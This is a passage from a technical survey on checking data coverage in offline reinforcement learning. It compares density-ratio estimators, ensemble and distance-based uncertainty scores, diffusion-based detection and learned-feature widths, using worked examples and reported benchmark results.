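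In practice, a learned classifier decides what is uncovered. It gives each pair a value $c(x)$ of 1 (keep) or 0 (reject), and minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,\overline{c(x^0)}+\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_i\omega(x_i)\,c(x_i^+)+\frac{\tau}{n}\sum_i\{1-c(x_i)\},$$

where $\tau$ is a clipping level. Keeping a region costs as much as the policy's behaviour that arrives there, and rejecting it costs $\tau$ times its share of the data. With $\tau=20$, a region that receives 3 per cent of the policy's behaviour but holds 0.1 per cent of the data costs 0.03 to keep and 0.02 to reject, so the classifier rejects it. Records in rejected regions get weight $\tau$, so the total loses only the excess. Behaviour that arrives where there are no data disappears completely. "Uncovered" again means that the ratio exceeds a chosen level, as judged by a classifier from a chosen class.

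The guarantee for this version bounds the average absolute error of the ratio, but it requires more assumptions. The classifier class must contain a good approximation to the correct keep-or-reject rule for every ratio the procedure might produce, and the clipping level must grow with the logarithm of $n$. When many pairs have ratios near the clipping level, the statistical error may shrink only as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it would take eight times as many records.

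Van der Laan and Kallus tested the method on a problem with eight contexts and two stages. The queried policy always takes one action. In covered contexts, the behaviour policy takes that action a quarter of the time, which gives a true ratio of 4. In the other contexts, it never takes that action. They varied the share of covered contexts from none to all and placed the coverage gap either at the start of a run or later. The table shows median errors relative to the true coverage-stopped ratio, over 300 runs with 10,000 records each.

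| Method | Error of the ratio | Error of the total mass |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage-stopped FORE | 0.032 | 0.009 |
| Standard FORE | 1.154 | 0.475 |
| Standard FORE, clipped at 20 afterwards | 0.626 | 0.164 |

Clipping the finished weights seems to be a poor substitute for removing the uncovered behaviour during the updates. With 10,000 records, the classifier kept no uncovered contexts in any run. With 2,000 records, it kept one uncovered context in one of 300 runs. When the data covered every context, the coverage-stopped version did about as well as the standard one.

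These results are good, but the problem is easy because every context recurs hundreds of times in the larger samples, and the true ratio is either 4 or infinite, so a clipping level of 20 easily separates the two cases. The experiment does not test a policy that enters states unlike any in the data, or one whose ratios lie close to the clipping level.

### How a function class can hide a gap

Ratio estimators search within a class of functions, and the theory often requires that class to be bounded. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) explicitly assumes that every candidate ratio lies between 0 and a constant. Such an estimator returns a finite ratio whatever the data, so the maximum of its estimate is not evidence that the concentrability coefficient is finite. Some methods drop the bound. *Harnessing Density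 Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) allows infinite ratios in the class but uses only clipped versions of them, which are also finite.

The flow equation can show that a ratio is wrong, but only with suitable test functions. For policy B and the original toy log, if the test functions depend only on the state, every flow equation is satisfied by ratios of 0 for "cool, slow" and 3.3 for both "cool, fast" and "hot, slow". These ratios average 1, and none is large. But they are policy A's ratios, and policy B's ratio is infinite at the state-action pair missing from the log.

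The mistake arises because any non-negative solution of the flow equations for states is the occupancy of some policy, a result that Zhan and colleagues use, but not necessarily of the policy in question. Knowing the behaviour policy would prevent this particular mistake, since the action ratio gives "hot, slow" a weight of zero under policy B.

A finer test function also reveals the gap. Let $f$ be 1 for a hot machine running fast and 0 otherwise. No run starts there, so the right-hand side of the flow equation is 0. Two thirds of the weighted records lead to a hot machine, which policy B would then run fast, so the left-hand side is $-0.5\times0.67=-0.33$. The two sides differ because policy B often reaches this pair, but the data contain no records of it.

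This suggests two checks on records that the estimator did not use:

- **Total mass.** Compute the average weight without rescaling, from a method that allows totals below 1.
- **Flow-equation error.** Compare the two sides of the equation for test functions that single out groups of pairs where the policy arrives, distinguishing actions as well as states. For a coverage-stopped ratio, use functions that are zero outside the region the classifier keeps.

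Both have limited precision. If the weights average at most 1 and none exceeds $C$, their average square is at most $C$, so for a test function between 0 and 1 the standard error of the left-hand side is at most about $\sqrt{C/n}$. With $C=20$ and 10,000 independent held-out records, this bound is about 0.045, so flow errors much below 0.1 may be hard to distinguish from noise.

Passing the checks is also weaker evidence than failing them. Liu and colleagues prove that the largest flow error bounds the error in the occupancy if the test functions include, for every state, the expected discounted number of future visits to it. Those functions depend on the true dynamics, so the verifier cannot confirm that the test functions include them.

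The total mass from coverage-stopped FORE also depends on which unseen pairs its classifier treats as similar to recorded ones, and the same data can give a total near 1 or near 0. Suppose the class of log-ratios includes a free constant, as most do. If the classifier keeps every pair, the best constant makes the new total equal to $(1-\gamma)$ plus $\gamma$ times the old one. A total that starts at 1 then stays at 1, however much behaviour is missing, unless the limits on the ratio interfere. A classifier that is too flexible makes the total too low instead. In a large state space, hardly any pair recurs, so the classifier can keep every recorded pair and reject every pair where the policy starts or arrives. This brings its objective to zero, and the fitted total falls to almost nothing, even if the queried policy is the behaviour policy itself.

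## Detecting unfamiliar states and actions with neural networks

Covariance width requires a feature map that the verifier trusts, and density-ratio estimators require a suitable function class. Often the verifier has only a list of numbers for each state and action and a neural network that predicts the next state. Researchers then use scores that networks can produce for any input, based on the disagreement among several models, the distance to the nearest records, or the density of the records around the query. A verifier can stop each simulated run at the first state-action pair whose score exceeds a threshold and use the share of stopped runs to estimate the missing mass. The accuracy of this estimate is limited by how well the score identifies pairs that the data doesn't cover.

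### Why models fitted to the same data disagree

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same records from different random starting weights, often with a different record order or random subsample for each network. Training pulls the networks towards the same predictions where records are plentiful, but they extrapolate in different ways where there are no records to correct them (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*).

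This argument depends on how the models are initialized and regularized, as a linear model shows. In the earlier example, a third feature is zero in every record. Gradient descent never changes that feature's coefficient, because its gradient is zero on every record. At the query $(0,0,1)$, each model therefore predicts its own random starting value, and the size of the disagreement depends on how the programmer drew the starting weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks the unused coefficient to zero in every model, so they all predict zero at this query even though the data contain no information about the third feature. Training each model on a different subsample doesn't restore the disagreement, because the feature is zero in every subsample too. The covariance width at the same query is still 1, the largest possible value for a vector of length 1 when $\lambda=1$.

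The standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions equals the covariance width if the coefficients have a Gaussian prior with variance $1/\lambda$, the noise has variance one, and the ensemble members are random draws from the Bayesian posterior. Ordinary training does not sample members from this posterior.

A small ensemble can agree by chance even when its networks extrapolate independently. If the predictions for one coordinate are independent draws from the same normal distribution, two networks' predictions fall within half a standard deviation of each other 28 per cent of the time, and four networks' predictions all do about 1.5 per cent of the time. Networks with the same architecture tend to extrapolate alike, which makes chance agreement more common.

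### MOReL and the halt state

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use disagreement to build a pessimistic model for training policies. They divide state-action pairs into known and unknown. Known pairs follow the fitted dynamics. An unknown pair leads to an absorbing state called HALT, which carries a penalty at every step. In the theory, a pair counts as known only if one can guarantee that the total variation distance between its predicted and true next-state distributions is at most $\alpha$. (This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.)

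Let rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, let the penalty be $-R$, and suppose the starting distribution is known. If $J_p(\pi)$ is the policy's value in the pessimistic model, then

$$J(\pi)-\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\mathbb E[\gamma^{T}]-\frac{2\gamma R\,\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \le\ J_p(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi)+\frac{2\gamma R\,\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $T$ is the step at which the policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. The expectation $\mathbb E[\gamma^T]$ is the missing mass from the previous section, with "unknown" in place of "uncovered".

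The right-hand inequality holds for every policy, so a verifier can use it to bound the real value from below. But the bound is useful only if the predictions are very accurate. With $R=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the error term is 198, while the value can only range from $-100$ to 100. Reducing the term to 10 would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.0005.

The implementation cannot provide the guarantee that the theorem requires. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and compute

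$$\text{disc}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\|f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\|_2,$$

where $f_i$ is the mean next state that network $i$ predicts. A pair is unknown if this score exceeds a threshold, which they tune. The score can differ greatly from the total variation distance. In a deterministic environment, the distance between the true next state and any Gaussian prediction is 1, however accurate the prediction, because a Gaussian gives every single point probability zero. The theorem would then treat every pair as unknown, while four accurate networks would agree closely. The networks may also agree on a prediction that is wrong.

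*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses a variant closer to the implementation and proves a performance guarantee for it. The variant scores each state-action pair by the largest disagreement between any two models consistent with the data. If the true environment is among those models, this disagreement is at least as large as the fitted model's error. Four trained networks are only a small sample of the consistent models, so their disagreement can be smaller than the error.

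In experiments with simulated walking and hopping robots, MOReL achieved the best return in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset. During training, Kidambi and colleagues also compared each policy's value in the pessimistic model with its real value, a comparison more relevant to a verifier. The pessimistic value never substantially exceeded the real one. But training had penalised these policies for reaching HALT, so they probably stayed mostly where the networks agreed, which a policy trained elsewhere may not do.

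### MOPO and the reward penalty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward instead of stopping the run. This lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar ground. Their bound starts from an exact identity. Let $V^\pi$ be the policy's true value function, and let

$$G(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V^\pi(s')]-\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V^\pi(s')]$$

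be the error in the expected value of the next state. Then

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\hat d^\pi}[G(s,a)],$$

where $\hat d^\pi$ is the policy's occupancy in the fitted model. The verifier can simulate this occupancy, so the concentrability coefficient does not appear.

The identity holds on the toy machine with policy B and a reward of 1 for each hot step. The true value is 2 from a hot state and 1 from a cool one. For a hot machine running fast, the model's expected next value is 1.5 instead of 2, so $G=-0.5$. The model's occupancy of this pair is 0.4 and $\gamma$ is one half, so the error in $J$ is $-0.2$. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ to get a share of steps gives $-0.1$, the gap between the model's 40 per cent and the true 50 per cent.

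In practice $G$ is unknown, because it depends on the true dynamics. Yu and colleagues therefore assume an admissible error estimator, a function $u(s,a)$ that is at least as large as the model's error at every pair. If the error is the total variation distance and rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, then

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi)-\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E_{\hat d^\pi}[u(s,a)].$$

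Adding the penalty instead of subtracting it gives an upper bound. For the toy machine, the model's estimate of one half for the missing pair can be off by at most one half, so $u=0.5$ there and 0 at the three pairs that the model predicts exactly. The share of hot steps is therefore between 20 and 60 per cent. A claim that the share is at most 45 per cent passed in the unpenalised model but no longer passes.

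Each network in MOPO's ensemble predicts a Gaussian distribution over next states, and the implemented $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. This $u$ is not an upper bound of the kind described above. The networks learn the standard deviations from the scatter of the recorded next states, so these values mainly reflect noise in the records. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they tune the penalty's weight by hand.

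### How well ensemble scores track model error

*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that the MOPO experiments used only a noise-based estimator, and that later work tried other ensemble scores in the same algorithm. One is the ensemble variance, which is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the predicted means. The table compares the square root of the ensemble variance with the MOReL and MOPO scores for four networks that each predict a single number.

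| Situation | Predictions | MOReL score | MOPO score | Ensemble standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many records, noisy environment | all $1\pm2$ | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| No records, noise-free environment | $0,0,4,4$, each $\pm0.1$ | 4 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Only the MOReL score ranks the pair without records as less familiar. The MOPO score ranks it as more familiar, and the ensemble variance is nearly the same for both pairs.

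On standard benchmarks, though, the ensemble variance does well. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used a simulator to compare several penalties with the true prediction error. In a model-generated run of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the ensemble variance followed the true error most closely. It also often outperformed the MOPO and MOReL penalties in the wider comparison. The simulated robots in these benchmarks move with almost no randomness, so a large predicted standard deviation probably reflects difficulty in fitting the data. In a noisy environment, the same score could flag familiar state-action pairs.

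In the comparison, uncertainty also correlated better with model error than with distribution shift. A network may extrapolate correctly to a state-action pair far from any record, and a low uncertainty score then correctly indicates low error even though the data do not cover the pair. For a claim about the policy's value, model error matters, not coverage itself. But without next states from the real environment, the verifier cannot tell a correct extrapolation from a wrong one that all the networks share.

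Ensembles remain common, and *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes the standard deviation of their predictions as the usual uncertainty score in model-based methods. The paper's method gives more weight to the models that predict worse outcomes. Its value estimate is a lower bound on the true value, up to a regularisation term, if the ensemble contains the true dynamics. The paper describes this condition as realistic when data coverage is sufficient, but a verifier testing coverage can't assume sufficient coverage.

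The robust method of Lin, Fu and colleagues computes each value using the ensemble member that predicts the worst outcome. They report that values are lower where uncertainty is high, but this largely follows from choosing the worst prediction wherever the models disagree.

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) criticises ensembles for needing many members and for often confusing environmental noise with lack of data. It replaces the ensemble with an epinet, a single network that takes a random input alongside the state and gives a different prediction for each random draw. This saves memory and computation, but the training loss may be smallest when all the predictions are the same, so early stopping or other regularisation is needed to keep them different.

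### Distance scores and random network distillation

The simplest alternative is to measure the distance from the query to the nearest recorded state-action pair. If the true values and the fitted predictions both change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the error at the query exceeds the error at that pair by at most $2L$ times the distance. The verifier has to store the records, choose units for each coordinate and justify $L$.

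Distances become less informative as the number of coordinates grows. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has 17 numbers for the state and 6 for the action. If a million records were spread evenly over this 23-dimensional space, a cube would have to span 55 per cent of each coordinate's range to contain one record on average. Real records usually lie near a smaller set of possible movements, which reduces the problem, but irrelevant coordinates still add to the distance.

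The Mahalanobis distance is cheaper because it needs only the mean $m$ and covariance matrix $S$ of the records:

$$M(x)=\sqrt{(x-m)^\top S^{-1}(x-m)}.$$

If the features include a constant and the regulariser is negligible, the squared covariance width is $(1+M(x)^2)/n$, so the covariance width and the Mahalanobis distance $M(x)$ rank queries in the same order. The Mahalanobis distance works well when the records form a single cloud, but it can miss a gap in the middle of the data. Suppose half of the drivers in a log swerved hard left around an obstacle (action $-1$) and the other half swerved hard right (action $+1$). Every recorded action has distance 1, while driving straight ahead, which nobody did, has distance 0.

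*Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives a distance from a learned dynamics model and uses it as a penalty in place of ensemble spread. The penalty is meant to be an upper bound on the true model error. Learning the distance from the same records creates further problems, which the next section covers.

Random network distillation uses a network with fixed random weights and a second network trained to copy its outputs on the recorded state-action pairs. The score for a new pair is the error in the second network's copy. The method requires training only one extra network, and noise in the next states doesn't affect it because training doesn't use them. It assumes that the second network copies poorly on pairs unlike the recorded ones. If both networks were linear and the recorded pairs spanned the input space, the second network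 would copy the first perfectly, and the score would be zero even far from the data.

### Diffusion models and DOSER

Density scores measure how probable a query is under a generative model of the records. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, note a well-known difficulty, which is that some generative models give unfamiliar inputs higher likelihoods than familiar ones. Their method, DOSER, instead uses diffusion models, which learn to recover data after someone has added noise. One model learns the recorded actions for each state, and another learns the recorded states. To score an action $a$ in state $s$, DOSER adds noise of a randomly chosen size $\sigma$ and makes a single attempt to remove it:

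$$\mathcal E(s,a)=\|a-D(a+\sigma\epsilon,\sigma,s)\|_2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $D$ is the denoising network. An action counts as unfamiliar if its error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data. States get a score in the same way.

The example of the swerving drivers shows why this can work. With $\sigma=0.5$, an ideal denoiser pulls every noisy action towards $-1$ or $+1$. The average error is about 0.07 for the recorded actions and 0.74 for driving straight ahead, so the score detects the gap in the data that the Mahalanobis distance missed. With very large noise, the denoiser can only return the average recorded action, 0, so driving straight ahead gets the lower error. Wang and colleagues report that random noise sizes make the score more robust than a single fixed size.

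They also tested detection directly, using 5,000 recorded pairs and 5,000 unfamiliar ones made by adding Gaussian noise to the actions. The threshold was the 99th percentile of the errors on familiar pairs. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a random unfamiliar pair scores higher than a random familiar one.

| Scale of the added noise | Perturbed actions missed | Familiar actions flagged | AUROC |
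|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.9% | 0.964 |
| 1.0 | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.998 |
| 5.0 | 0% | 0.9% | 1.000 |

The smallest perturbation is the most relevant to a verifier, since a queried policy may differ only moderately from the behaviour policy. At that scale, DOSER missed more than two in five perturbed actions, although some of those it missed may have been close to other records. Its perfect result at scale 5.0 is less impressive because actions in these simulators normally lie between $-1$ and 1, so a simple range check would also catch nearly all of the perturbed actions unless they were clipped. The test also changed only actions, so it did not measure detection of unfamiliar states.

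In another test, Wang and colleagues trained the diffusion models on one dataset and found larger errors on a different dataset from the same robot. One comparison treated HalfCheetah's "medium" data as familiar and its "medium-expert" data as unfamiliar. According to Yu and colleagues, however, half of a medium-expert dataset comes from a partly trained or random policy, and medium data also come from a partly trained policy. Many of the supposedly unfamiliar state-action pairs may therefore resemble the training data.

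Wang and colleagues also compared DOSER with other scores in a one-dimensional task, where the state is a position and the action is a step. An ensemble of five dynamics models often scored unfamiliar state-action pairs as familiar, which they attribute to a confusion between noise and lack of data. A simpler explanation may be that the networks could extrapolate correctly, since the next position is presumably the current position plus the step. In that case the ensemble would still detect model error well, despite being poor at detecting missing data.

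After flagging an unfamiliar action, DOSER decides whether it is beneficial or detrimental. It predicts the next state with a learned dynamics model, and accepts the action if that state looks familiar and its estimated value is at least as high as that of the next state after the best familiar action. This decision relies on the model's predictions for state-action pairs where data are scarce. To test how much the model's accuracy matters, Wang and colleagues replaced it with versions trained for 10,000 and 20,000 steps instead of the full 100,000. Returns fell on both HalfCheetah datasets. On one of them, DOSER with a poorly trained model could do worse than a version that penalises all unfamiliar actions and uses no dynamics model. The experiment measured returns, so it does not show how many actions DOSER misclassified.

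Adding a disagreement check did not improve returns. The check used an ensemble of five dynamics models and rejected a prediction if its variance exceeded the 99th percentile on the training data, which affected fewer than 5 per cent of actions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the dynamics model may already extrapolate well, or that five models may be too few to reveal its errors, but it is impossible to tell from the returns which explanation is right.

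### Higher returns are weak evidence of detection

Most papers on these scores test whether the scores help train a better policy. An experiment by Yu and colleagues shows why this is a poor test of detection. They trained MOPO with several penalties, including the true model error taken from the simulator. The table gives average returns for HalfCheetah on an ordinary running task and a jumping task that requires behaviour missing from the data.

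| Penalty | Running | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | $-981$ |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 3,577 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 4,017 |
| True model error | 6,984 | 3,819 |

On the running task, MOPO's usual penalty gave no better returns on average than no penalty, although returns varied less between training runs. On the jumping task, it gave slightly better returns than using the true model error as the penalty, even though no score can detect model error better than the error itself. Besides how well the penalty detects error, the return depends on the penalty's weight, the training algorithm and which regions the policy moves toward.

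Poor returns are equally hard to interpret. On a Hopper dataset that includes expert behaviour, MOPO scored 23.7, while imitating the data scored 111.9. In theory, MOPO should do at least about as well as the behaviour policy if the error estimates are valid and are small along that policy's path. The result suggests that the error estimates, their weight or the policy training failed, but it doesn't show which. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance present in the data.

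A threshold chosen for good returns may be unsuitable for testing coverage. For some datasets with expert behaviour, Wang and colleagues set DOSER's threshold at the 80th percentile of the training errors, which flags a fifth of the recorded actions as unfamiliar. This caution may be useful during training, but a verifier using the same threshold would get many false alarms.

| Score | What it needs | What it misses |
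|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Several dynamics models that extrapolate differently | Errors that all the models share |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | Models that predict their own noise, with larger values where data are thin | Confident errors; it also flags familiar but noisy pairs |
| Ensemble variance | Several models that predict means and noise | The difference between noise and lack of data |
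| Nearest-neighbour distance | Stored records, suitable units and smooth dynamics | Abrupt changes near a record; it is less informative with many coordinates |
| Mahalanobis distance | A mean and covariance matrix, and records in one cloud | Gaps between clusters |
| Random network distillation | One extra trained network that copies poorly away from the records | Unfamiliar inputs where the copy still works |
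| Diffusion denoising error | Diffusion models for actions and states, and suitable noise sizes | Moderate changes in actions; model errors at familiar pairs |

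## Why the test can fail when the features were learned

Covariance width bounds a model's error if the verifier knows the true feature map. The map is usually unknown, so the verifier takes the features from a network trained on the same records that the test uses. The network learns which differences between recorded state-action pairs matter for predicting the next state, but the records provide no evidence about how an unrecorded pair differs from the recorded ones.

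### A wrong map that fits the data perfectly

Suppose a log holds 100 records of action $a$, all with the true feature vector $(1,0)$, and ten of them end in a dangerous state. The queried policy takes action $b$, which the behaviour policy never takes. Action $b$ has the true feature vector $(0,1)$ and leads to a dangerous state 80 per cent of the time. With $\lambda=1$, the matrix $\Lambda$ has 101 and 1 on its diagonal, so the query has width 1.

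Now suppose training produces a map that also sends $b$ to $(1,0)$. This map makes the same predictions as the true one for every record, so it fits the data equally well. But the query's width is now $1/\sqrt{101}=0.0995$, as if the log held 100 records of that query. The table applies the earlier error bound for known features, at 95 per cent confidence.

| | True map, 100 records | Learned map, 100 records | Learned map, 10,000 records |
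|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the query | 1 | 0.0995 | 0.0100 |
| Supposed limit on the error | 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.064 |
| Predicted probability of danger | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Actual error | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the true map, the limit of 5.3 is correct but uninformative, and the verifier can tell this from the large width. The error exceeds the limit computed from the learned map, and more records of $a$ widen the gap, because the limit keeps shrinking while the error stays at 0.70.

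No statistic computed from the records under the learned map can reveal this. Each recorded pair has the same vector under both maps, so the likelihood and the covariance matrix are also the same. The error on held-out records is the same too, because those records come from the same behaviour policy and never contain $b$.

The verifier can distinguish action $b$ from action $a$, but many differences between states or actions have no effect on what happens next, and a map is learned in order to ignore those differences. If $b$ behaved like $a$, the collapsed map would be correct, and a map that separated them would cause a false alarm. The data are equally probable whether or not $b$ behaves like $a$.

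A learned map can also make the width too small without merging the two actions. Predictions in a low-rank MDP depend only on the product of the features and the next-state factors, so a network can divide a feature by 100 and multiply the matching factor by 100 without changing any prediction. If this shrinks the query's vector to $(0,0.01)$, its width falls from 1 to 0.01. Recomputing the widths with a much smaller $\lambda$ reveals this error, because the width rises to 10 at $\lambda=10^{-6}$, but it does not reveal a merged vector, whose width stays at about 0.1 for any small $\lambda$.

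### What REP-LCB can still guarantee

Uehara, Zhang and Sun studied how much a width-based penalty can achieve with learned features. Their offline algorithm, REP-LCB, appears in *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Uehara, Zhang and Sun, 2021). It treats the learned features as if they were the true ones:

1. From a class $\mathcal M$ of candidate models, choose the features $\hat\phi$ and next-state factors $\hat\psi$ that make the recorded next states most probable. Their product is the fitted model $\hat P$.
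2. Compute $\hat\Lambda=\sum_i\hat\phi_i\hat\phi_i^\top+\lambda I$ from the same records.
3. Set the penalty $\hat b(s,a)=\min\{\alpha\,\|\hat\phi(s,a)\|_{\hat\Lambda^{-1}},\,2\}$.
4. Find the policy with the highest value in $\hat P$ when the reward is $r-\hat b$.

A verifier can replace the last step with an evaluation of the queried policy under the penalised reward.

The bound for known features relied on the prediction error having the form $\phi^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)$, from which the width factors out. With learned features, the error is $\hat\phi^\top\hat\theta-\phi^{\star\top}\theta$, which has no common vector to factor out. In the example, the prediction of 0.10 comes from $(1,0)$ and the true value of 0.80 from $(0,1)$, so the width of $(1,0)$ is unrelated to the true value. Uehara and colleagues stress that their penalty does not bound the model's error at each pair.

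A weaker property survives, which they call near-pessimism at the initial state distribution. Scale the rewards so that the total discounted reward of any run lies between 0 and 1, and let $\omega$ be the largest value of $1/\pi_D(a\mid s)$ over all states and actions, where $\pi_D$ is the behaviour policy. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true value and $\hat J_b(\pi)$ its value in the fitted model with the penalised reward. If $\mathcal M$ contains the true model, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy satisfies

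$$\hat J_b(\pi)-J(\pi)\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{\omega\,\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)\,n}}.$$

The penalised value is therefore a lower bound on the true value, apart from a term that shrinks with more data. Because this bound holds for all policies at once, a verifier can apply it to a policy that someone else supplied.

The proof gets around the missing common vector by looking one step back. Let $f(s,a)$ be the model's error at a pair. After the start of a run, the policy reaches each pair from an earlier one, and the fitted model's transition probabilities are linear in $\hat\phi$ at that earlier pair. In the fitted model, the expected error at the next pair is therefore

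$$\mathbb E[f(s',a')\mid s,a]=\hat\phi(s,a)^\top v,\qquad v=\sum_{s',a'}\hat\psi(s')\,\pi(a'\mid s')\,f(s',a').$$

Only one feature map appears here, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applies again. The size of $v$ depends mainly on the average squared error over the data, which is small for the maximum-likelihood model. The width at one pair thus limits the expected error at the next pair, and over a whole run the penalties offset the errors. However, a pair with a small width can still have a large error itself, so the theorem does not justify flagging single pairs or stopping a simulated run at the first pair whose width exceeds a threshold.

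The worked failure is consistent with the theorem, because $\omega$ is infinite when the behaviour policy never takes $b$. If the policy instead took $b$ once in 100 steps on average, $\omega$ would be at least 100. With 100 records, the bound would then exceed 1 (ignoring constants), which is uninformative for values between 0 and 1. With 10,000 records the bound would be tighter, but the log would also contain about 100 records of $b$, and the collapsed map would no longer fit them.

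A finite $\omega$ rules out the gaps that a verifier wants to detect. If every action has positive probability in every state, and logged runs start in the same way as the policy's runs, then every state-action pair the policy can reach has positive frequency in the data distribution, so the missing mass is zero by assumption. The original toy machine violates this condition because its operator never ran it fast when it was hot.

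The penalties are also large. With ten features, $\omega=4$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)=10$ and all unknown constants set to 1, the theorem's choice of $\alpha$ is about 31. If 100,000 records are spread evenly over the ten feature directions, every recorded pair has a width of about 0.01 and a penalty of about 0.3. The discounted penalties over a run then add up to about 3, although the total reward cannot exceed 1. Reducing that sum to 0.3 would take about ten million records.

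For a learner, Uehara and colleagues prove that the policy from REP-LCB falls short of any comparison policy $\pi$ by at most

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{d^4\,\omega^2\,\kappa^\star_\pi\,\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^4\,n}},$$

where $\kappa^\star_\pi$ is the relative condition number computed with the true features $\phi^\star$. The learner never needs to know this number. A verifier who wanted to report it would need both the true features and the policy's real occupancy. Using the learned features instead can give a completely wrong answer: in the worked failure, the number is 1 under the learned map, as for perfect coverage, but infinite under the true one.

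One could instead take the largest relative condition number over all candidate maps. Uehara and colleagues derive a guarantee of this form for a different algorithm. The guarantee does not require knowing which map is true, but it still depends on the policy's occupancy. Its coverage number is never smaller than $\kappa^\star_\pi$, and its error shrinks only as $n^{-1/5}$, so halving the error takes 32 times as many records.

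### Feature collapse in trained networks

Feature collapse occurs when a learned map gives unfamiliar inputs nearly the same feature vectors as familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in deep kernel learning, where a network turns inputs into features and a Gaussian process makes predictions from them. The Gaussian process is less certain about inputs whose features lie far from those of the training data, so it makes a confident prediction for an unfamiliar input if the network has given it nearly the same features as a familiar one.

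They argue that the training objective favours collapse. The objective combines a measure of fit with a complexity penalty, $\log|K+\sigma^2I|$, where $K$ contains the similarities between the records' features and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. At convergence the fit term approaches a constant, so training can improve the objective further only by reducing the penalty, which falls as the records' features become more alike.

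With a linear kernel, this penalty depends directly on covariance width. If $\lambda=\sigma^2$, its determinant equals $|\Lambda|$ times a factor that does not depend on the features. For 100 records with vectors of length 1 and $\lambda=1$, $|\Lambda|$ is $51\times51=2{,}601$ if the records split evenly between two perpendicular directions and 101 if they all share one. If both feature maps fit equally well, training favours the one that puts every record along a single direction.

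The determinant includes only recorded inputs, but the argument extends to unfamiliar ones because a network that removes a difference between records tends to remove it elsewhere too. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate this with two clusters of points in a plane. An unconstrained network collapsed the plane onto a line, which put a marked point from an unrelated area on top of one cluster. REP-LCB's likelihood objective has no determinant term, so it does not reward collapse in this way, but it does not penalise collapse at unrecorded pairs either.

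In a larger experiment, they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and used the classifiers' uncertainty to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those in SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They tested two deep-kernel methods, each with an ordinary network and with one constrained to roughly preserve distances between inputs.

| Method | Network | Accuracy | AUROC for detection |
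|---|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | constrained | 95.7% | 0.959 |
| SV-DKL | ordinary | 93.6% | 0.498 |
| GPDNN | constrained | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| GPDNN | ordinary | 93.7% | 0.876 |

Without the constraint, SV-DKL detected unfamiliar images no better than chance, although its accuracy was only two percentage points lower. Good predictions on familiar inputs are therefore weak evidence that a detector works. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also warn against comparing such models by their likelihood on ordinary test data, because this likelihood does not measure uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

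The ordinary networks also had a different architecture from the constrained ones, so some of the difference in the table may come from the architecture rather than the constraint. A standard network with the same architecture as the constrained ones, but no constraint and no Gaussian process, reached an AUROC of 0.932.

The width can also be small far from the data even when the features have not collapsed. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained SNGP on one-dimensional data with a gap in the middle. SNGP approximates a Gaussian process with a linear model on a fixed number of random features. With 1,000 records, its uncertainty in the gap was large, but with a million it was as small as at the records. Once the records span all the features, more data make the estimate of every coefficient more precise, so the width shrinks everywhere.

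In a linear MDP this is correct, because linearity determines the predictions in the gap. If the features are learned and the environment is only roughly linear in them, the small width is misleading. This could easily happen with a verifier that has millions of records and a few hundred learned features.

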